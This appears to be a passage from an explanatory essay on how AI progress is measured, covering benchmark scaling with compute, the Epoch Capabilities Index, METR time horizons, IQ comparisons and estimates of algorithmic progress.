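| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain average loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 15 |
| BBH | 5 | 24 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 27 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 6 |
| C-Eval | 6 | 16 |
| CMMLU, a Chinese exam | 6 | 16 |

Weighting helped a lot on every test except HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better. But the weights come from the benchmark scores, so the method needs a fresh set of scores for each new ability. An error of 8 points is still fairly large for deciding whether one model is better than another.

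The scores Ge and colleagues list show how much models' ability profiles can vary. Meta's Llama-2-70B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B, which has a fifth as many parameters, both scored 63.5% on GSM8K and were within a point of each other on MMLU. But Llama-2-70B led by 65% to 50% on BBH and trailed by 53% to 77% on CMMLU.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when the composition of the training data stayed the same, models with equal loss had similar abilities, even if they differed in size, amount of data or design. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above, because the composition of the data determines which abilities go with each level of loss, and compute determines how far the loss falls. A developer who keeps the same mix of data can therefore use loss to predict scores, but an outsider comparing models from different companies usually can't.

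### The best score at a given compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) dealt with the variety of recipes by estimating how well the best models do at each level of compute, rather than predicting a particular model's score. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 of their own, covering models released from 2022 to 2026. Most of the models had gone through post-training.

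For each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic curve that 98% of models at a given level of compute should fall on or below. They chose 98% rather than the highest score because single results can be misleading. For example, one model with about a billion parameters scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. The model's name includes the word "Benchmaxx", but they didn't investigate why it scored so much higher.

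| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated best score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Stable from one period to the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition maths | 54% | No |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

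To test whether the curve was stable over time, the team divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next, using only levels of compute that appeared in both. On four benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

That 2% measures how often models exceeded the curve, not the error in the predicted scores. It is also a fairly lenient check, because a curve that is far too high would cover 100% of models and still miss the target by only 2 points. A horizontal line that ignored compute had an average coverage error of 3.6%, against 2.2% for the logistic curve. Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter measure that penalises curves for being too high, on which the logistic curve beat the horizontal line by about a fifth. Compute clearly helps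 to predict the best scores, but these tests don't show that it determines them.

The longer check is more convincing. The team evaluated 2,400 additional models released between April 2024 and March 2026, and the old curves still lay above nearly all the best results. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where the best scores at a given level of compute kept rising, especially at high compute. Post-training improved scores most on mathematics and instruction-following, and much less on the other four tests. Developers were improving their post-training methods throughout this period, which may explain why the best mathematics scores kept rising.

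Test scores tracked compute less closely in models without post-training. Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, while the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently. So more compute seems to raise the best achievable score more reliably than it raises the score of a particular model.

### What a saturated test hides

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. MATH Level 5 is close to saturation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, which leaves larger models little room to do better. Their final estimate for models of that size on MMLU-Pro was only 52%, so that test could still show the advantage of a larger model.

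Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from near the bottom of the curve to near the top in little more than a year. The tier contains the hardest, research-level problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5% of 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

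The two scores come from different sets, and errors in an answer key can keep even a perfect mathematician from getting full marks, but corrections alone could hardly explain such a large rise. At the slope of 2.2 used earlier, the log-odds gain from 5% to 97.6% corresponds to three tenfold increases in compute. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives for leading models, training compute would have risen by only about 0.8 of a tenfold step in those 14 months. We can't tell from the scores whether the real curve for this test was about four times as steep as the invented one or much of the improvement came from something other than training compute.

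Near the top, the test can't measure further progress either. At the same slope, another tenfold increase in compute would take a model from 97.6% to 99.7%, or about one more problem out of 43. In the middle of the curve, the same increase would take a model from 50% to 90%, or 17 more problems.

With so few problems, luck also affects the score. If the 43 problems are a random sample of similar ones, a model that solves 42 of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 88% to 99.6%. At a slope of 2.2, a model at the top of that range would have about 40 times the training compute of one at the bottom.

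## Measuring capability on a single scale

FrontierMath Tier 4 can compare models over only a short period, because early language models would all have scored zero on it and it is now saturated. Two organisations have built scales that cover longer periods. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

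### How many tests become one number

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method from human testing. It places each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. Chess ratings work the same way, with the opponent's strength in place of the difficulty. Most versions of item response theory (IRT) also give each question a slope, because some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others.

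Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce the results. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. If model A scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, the hard test must be two units harder. If model B scores 50% on the hard test, B is two units more able than A, even though B never took the easy test. With enough overlap in which models took which tests, researchers can compare models that have no test in common.

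Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this method to build what became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They treated each benchmark as a single question and the model's score as the chance of success:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula contains neither dates nor training compute, so a steady rise in capability with either would be an empirical finding.

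The scale's zero and the size of its unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one common-sense test, WinoGrande, to zero. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI scaled the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. GPT-5 scored about two thirds higher than GPT-4 on the original scale and about a fifth higher on the public one. These percentages are meaningless because they depend on where zero was set, so only the gaps between models could be meaningful.

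The index now uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 (December 2024), at 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The record may now be higher, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's weekly newsletter called the latest frontier model in December 2026 (*AI #197*).

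### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's scale uses a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using software and research tasks that took people between one second and 16 hours.

METR first times skilled people on each task, usually over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used in early 2026, it lacked enough valid times and relied on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each model then tries each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

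log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are constants for each model. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). For example, if a is 3.6 and b is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes, but the model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks that take humans up to 13 minutes. The formula is again an IRT model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the AI itself takes, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours.

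*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time-horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

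METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For example, the January figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) gives 293. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress. The correction matters more for the trend, because lowering only the newest points makes growth look slower. The 89-day figure is therefore probably a little too short.

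A lack of hard tasks causes a larger error. To find where a model's success rate drops below 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours, though the longest tasks took people about 30 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Above that length, the estimate depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

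METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, but both figures are secondhand, from the technology news site The Information. The human times for the added tasks are also estimates, so the new scale is less reliable at the top than at the bottom.

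### The same progress on two scales

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some base year. If a new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same performance, it triples effective compute.

Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows tenfold a year, the ECI rises by 15 points a year and time horizons double every four months. The best model starts with an ECI of 150 and a time horizon of one hour.

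| Year | Effective compute | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 10 | 165 | 8 hours |
| 2 | 100 | 180 | 64 hours |
| 3 | 1,000 | 195 | 512 hours |

Each order of magnitude of effective compute adds 15 points to the ECI, which is exactly the logarithmic relation that Altman described. It also multiplies the time horizon by eight, with successive gains of 7, 56 and 448 hours. The horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.9, which is close to simple proportion. Returns to compute therefore appear to diminish steeply in the ECI column and hardly at all in the horizon column, although the models are the same.

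These rates are close to the real ones. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose by 41 points and the time horizon went from 4 minutes to about 40 hours, a 600-fold increase, or roughly tenfold for every 15 points. Ho and colleagues compared the two scales and found that capability was close to linear in the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). They estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale, which corresponds to the time horizon growing 7.6-fold each year.

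The power in the example depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in horizon per tenfold increase in effective compute | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.52 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 0.90 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.00 |
| 89 days | 17 times | 1.23 |

At the seven-month rate, returns diminish considerably even on METR's scale, since ten times the compute gives only about three times the horizon. At the 89-day rate, returns increase. But none of these relations is logarithmic, and neither is the relation between compute and loss measured in nats.

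### Whether one scale is the natural one

Time has some advantages over the other candidate. Minutes have a true zero, twice as many minutes is twice as much, and employers pay for labour by the hour. But Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the single update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would have been a greater advance than all the progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5.

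He suggests that the growth is exponential partly because the time a person needs for a task rises very steeply as the task gets harder relative to their ability. METR's engineers, for example, finished some tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set the baseline times. The engineers knew the code better, but few people would call them ten times as capable. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a particular kind of worker. Taking the logarithm of the time removes much of the exponential growth.

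Equal steps in the logarithm of task time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with log time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The IRT ability scores they calculated for each model matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), so METR's chart represents ability on its tasks well even where the number of minutes is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than a day should follow the same pattern.

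The ECI is based on item response theory (IRT). In the simplest form of IRT, every question has the same slope, and each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Equal steps therefore have a real meaning, at least for answering test questions. But the ECI's benchmarks have different slopes, so the same gain in points multiplies the odds by different factors on different tests. The logistic curve is also a convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

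Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference overall. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models. He worries more that the tests change along with the models. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models, and these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. This could account for some of the acceleration that Epoch AI found after April 2024. METR's suite has a similar break between very short tasks and longer ones, so its agreement with the ECI may not be independent confirmation. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

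Claims about speed are the most sensitive to how much progress each point on the scale represents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on a November 2026 METR investigation that used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which METR described as about two years of historical progress in one. That description holds only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down, which the confidence interval doesn't test.

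None of these scales can be used to determine how much more intelligent one model is than another. The log-odds scale is the right one for predicting test scores, and the time horizon is closer to what an employer wants to know. Altman's logarithm works for predicting test scores but not for the employer's purpose.

### IQ points per order of magnitude

An author writing online in August 2026 tried to choose between the scales by comparing AI benchmarks with IQ tests. On a typical benchmark, models' scores rise from about 10% to about 90% as effective compute grows tenfold. On a typical IQ-test question, the share of people who answer correctly rises by the same amount as IQ increases by about 50 points. If the two increases are equivalent, each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points. The author calls this figure a guess, gives a range of 25 to 100, and infers from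 it that extreme superintelligence would need an enormous amount of compute.

The argument also includes a defence of the logarithmic scale. Benchmark scores form symmetrical curves of fairly similar width when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but lopsided curves of very different widths when plotted against compute itself.

One critic replied that test designers create this pattern, because they don't release tests that models already pass and they set the difficulty so that a new test will last for a while. The curves would then look much the same however fast AI improved. The author answered that the logarithmic scale still gives the simplest description. That is a fair defence of using logarithms, although the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to 12 benchmarks isn't symmetrical on a logarithmic scale either. But it doesn't justify the figure of 50. Scores rise more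 slowly on a benchmark with a wider mix of easy and hard questions, so the benchmark's width in orders of magnitude depends partly on the designer's choices.

Another critic objected that loss follows a power law in the amount of data, not a logarithm. The author accepted this for loss but not for performance on tasks, and then withdrew part of the comparison with IQ. The most widely used IQ tests convert scores to fit a bell curve, so their points, unlike IRT scores, aren't logarithmic by construction. The author still thought that one unit of log-odds on a typical test question was worth about 7 to 15 IQ points. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units, or about 31 to 66 IQ points, which is consistent with the original guess for the human half of the comparison.

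Small models pose a further problem. If training data scales in proportion to parameters, a model half the size takes a quarter of the compute and should score about 30 IQ points lower. A critic said that the smaller versions of current models don't seem that much less intelligent. The author attributed this to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model then benefits from the compute used to train the large one, which isn't counted in its own total.

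Direct testing gives a lower figure. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives models IQ-style questions that are meant to be absent from their training data. Scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year, as the argument assumes, then each tenfold increase added only 15 to 20 points, which is below the bottom of the argument's range. The author treats this as a lower bound, because a model that is weak on a few kinds of question gains slowly on the test as a whole, but it may instead mean that 50 is too high. A better experiment would give the same unpublished questions to people and models and compare the widths of the two sets of curves.

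Even a good match wouldn't show that human IQ depends on compute. The brains of two people 50 IQ points apart don't differ tenfold in size or energy use, as the author acknowledges.

### Whether intelligence comes in quantities

All these scales rest on the assumption that there is an amount of something to measure, which Mike Brock disputes in a December 2026 essay for his newsletter, Notes from the Circus. He doesn't define intelligence, but he argues that Altman's formula and any chart that extends a line of "intelligence" into the future require equal steps to represent equal amounts, and that nobody has shown they do.

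Brock takes his test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that it must be possible to order the instances of a quantity and to add them together. Length meets both conditions. For example, a one-metre plank and a two-metre plank laid end to end are as long as a three-metre plank. But an IQ of 140 isn't the sum of two IQs of 70 in any comparable sense, because the score only shows how far someone is from the average of a reference group.

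The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation. It ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Mineralogists know the steps are uneven because they can also measure hardness in other ways, but intelligence has no such independent measure.

The usual reply is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman found this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a common factor, now called g. AI models show a similar pattern across benchmarks, which is why the ECI works as well as it does. Brock accepts the pattern but doesn't accept that a common factor explains it. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that separate abilities produce the same correlations if they help one another develop. An even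 simpler alternative for AI is that a developer who spends more on training can improve many unrelated skills at once.

A formal definition doesn't remove the problem. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. But simplicity depends on the reference computer used to measure it. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that changing the reference computer can reorder the agents and rank a policy of doing nothing near the top.

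Brock's objection is strong against the claim that intelligence itself equals a logarithm, but much weaker against claims about particular measurements. The claim that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of passing a particular test by nine could be true or false whether or not intelligence is a quantity, and so could a claim about the length of software tasks. People who make these narrower claims have to show that the tests reflect something they care about.

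### Uneven abilities

A single score also combines abilities that don't rise together. Suppose model A succeeds on 95% of coding steps and 45% of steps that need judgment, while model B succeeds on 70% of each. Both average 70%. On a job that needs one step of each kind, A succeeds 43% of the time and B 49%. If coding counts three times as much as judgment in the average, A leads by 82.5% to 70%, although neither model has changed.

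Real models differ in this way. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics alongside the main index.

Time horizons have the same weakness, since almost all of METR's original tasks involved software. Nguyen and Fithian note that in a METR study of other fields, the time humans needed to answer questions about videos was a poor guide to whether AI could answer them. If a model fails short tasks about as often as long ones, its success rate doesn't cross 50% at any clear task length, so its time horizon means little.

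METR tested judgment more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet models of the same generation can reportedly complete a week-long task half the time when a program can check the result.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap appears in real work. He uses internal OpenAI data on the length of tasks that the company's AI systems complete with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may change the tasks they give an AI system as they learn what it can do. But workplace tasks often have unclear goals and depend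 on other people, and METR's original suite mostly left out tasks like these.

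## How much of the gain comes from training compute

Newer models are usually trained with more compute than older ones, but that is rarely the only difference. Developers have also improved model designs and training methods, filtered their text more carefully, and let models reason for longer before answering. Since 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. On a chart of capability against training compute alone, the gains from all these changes look like the effect of compute.

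### Effective compute

Effective compute counts better training methods as extra compute. Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score in the base year. Two years later, a developer trains a new model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need only a ninth of the compute for the same result. The new model's effective compute is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 90 times that of the old one. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, this is an increase of 1.95, of which 1 comes from added compute and 0.95 from better methods.

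Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2 to 60 times a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports for leading language models, the gain divides between compute and algorithms as follows.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share due to training compute, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% |
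| 6 times | 30 times | 47% |
| 16 times | 80 times | 37% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 28% |

The faster methods improve, the less a tenfold increase in training compute adds by itself. If the best models gain 15 points a year on an index, a tenfold increase adds about 13 points in the top row and 6 in the bottom one.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Suppose capability depends on compute and on methods that improve steadily with time:

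capability = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + r × years

If training compute grows about fivefold every year, or 0.7 of a tenfold step on a log scale, capability rises by 0.7b + r points a year, where b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute and r is the yearly gain from everything else. A rise of 15 points a year could mean that b is 10 and r is 8, or that b is 20 and r is 1. Both pairs fit the data equally well, and we couldn't tell which is right by collecting more data in which compute grows at the same steady rate.

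The real trends are nearly this steady. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. It also models algorithmic progress as partly a product of spending on compute, because researchers need compute to test ideas. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or answering users. Better methods therefore come partly from compute that isn't counted in a model's own total.

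Researchers can try to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods by comparing models of the same age that used different amounts of compute. But *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers don't choose their compute budgets at random. If the developers with the best methods in a given year use the least compute, their small models will score nearly as well as other developers' large ones. Compute will then seem to matter less than it does, and a researcher will credit too much of the improvement over time to methods. The error is reversed if the developers with the best methods use the most compute. Whitfill's summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, reports errors of up to a factor of four in a simple simulation. It also gives what Whitfill calls weak evidence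 that one widely used estimate is nine times too high.

### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The team, at MIT, used scores on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and calculated each model's training compute from its parameters and training tokens. They then fitted

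log-odds of the score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures improvements that spread across the field. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage over others with the same compute, its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model.

Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% correct takes 5.6 tenfold increases. The argument about IQ points in the previous section relied on one tenfold increase typically being enough, though that was an increase in effective compute rather than raw compute.

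Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, developers accounted for about 14%, and 47% was unexplained. But Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds.

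| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| The particular model | −1.3 |

By this estimate, compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose, but other features of GPT-4.5 lowered the score.

The result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, using figures from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the sizes of undisclosed models. That is about 60 times Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would account for 1.5 of the 2.5, or 60%, and the odd negative entry for the particular model would disappear. If GPT-4.5 used about as much compute as Grok 4, compute would account for 2.2.

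The team repeated the analysis without the models whose figures came from LifeArchitect.ai, and compute was still the main source of progress among the top models. This result is reassuring about the method, but the repeated analysis excludes the large closed models that the finding is mostly about.

Below the frontier, compute mattered less. Because of shared progress, a model in early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. That gain wasn't a steady trend, since all of it had appeared by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024. Differences between developers were larger. Small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same score, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would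 have needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to do as well.

These factors measure efficiency at answering MMLU-Pro questions. A developer that trains on similar questions will look efficient even if its models are no better at anything else. On MATH Level 5, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold, which Mertens and colleagues think may reflect some developers' focus on mathematics.

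### From 2 to 60 times a year

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law that let efficiency improve over time. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, or 22,000 over the whole period. They still found that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did.

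In the December 2025 paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues measured capability instead of loss. They estimated the effect of compute with methods held fixed by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, each with four models trained by the same recipe. A tenfold increase in training compute added 0.39 units on average, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and subtracting the effect of compute left about 0.3, a little over half. Getting 0.3 units from compute alone would take a sixfold increase, so the central estimate of algorithmic progress was six times a year.

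Estimates of progress ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year, mostly because results differed between model families. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.46 units in the Llama 2 family, which implies progress by a factor of 4 a year. It added only 0.28 in the Llama 3.1 family, which implies a factor of 20, because if compute contributed less, other causes must have contributed more. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was different and trusted its result less, but they had no good reason to exclude it.

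The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The post uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score fell. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Across these lines, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the researcher's own judgment gives a factor of 60. The researcher forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

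This is a different quantity from the gain at the frontier. The first developer to reach a score is just trying to get there, and may use far more compute than the task needs. Later developers can aim at the score directly, tune for the benchmark, or train a small model on a large one's answers. The MIRI estimate also covers post-training, which the 2024 estimate mostly left out. The lower rows of the earlier table combine these rates with growth in compute at the frontier, so they probably understate how much of the gain comes from training compute.

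The data from Mertens and colleagues can produce nearly the whole range of estimates. A 7.5-fold shared gain over roughly a year and a half is about 3.5-fold a year. They also tracked the smallest model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a score that a model from a major developer had already reached in January 2023. By the end of the sample, 26 months later, the compute required had fallen 50-fold among major developers, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it had fallen nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. The estimate here depends more on whether one measures average or record-setting models, and a few developers or all of them, than on any disagreement about the facts.

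The estimated rate of progress also depends on the score chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute image classifiers needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, close to the best result at the time, the estimated halving time was 0.67 months. That would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 250,000 a year, which is absurd as a general rate of progress.

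### Better methods that need more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the older network that Transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total gain below 100-fold.

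Training LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes revealed most of the missing gain. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage increased with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to 2017 levels of compute gave a factor of about 77. Extending them to 2023 levels and adding the other improvements gave a total factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year since 2012. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla advice on balancing model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

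If this is right, the effects of compute and better methods don't simply multiply. A better method may help a small developer only a little but help one with a large budget a great deal. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of the work, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

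Effective compute also depends on the model chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A developer who used the LSTM as the reference could report fast algorithmic progress for years without having found anything new.

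The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the totals rest on a very long extrapolation. The totals also differ between versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The earlier version gave 21,400, close to the 2024 estimate, and the conference abstract gives 6,930. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported than any of these totals.

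### How much of it is data

Most of these studies count any gain that compute doesn't explain as "algorithmic progress", including gains from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of data from that of model recipes. They compared changes in recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the more recent OLMo-2, with changes in open datasets over a similar period. The old dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest, such as UltraFineWeb, draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model. On a reading of the results that Patel and Han themselves call naive, better data accounted for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

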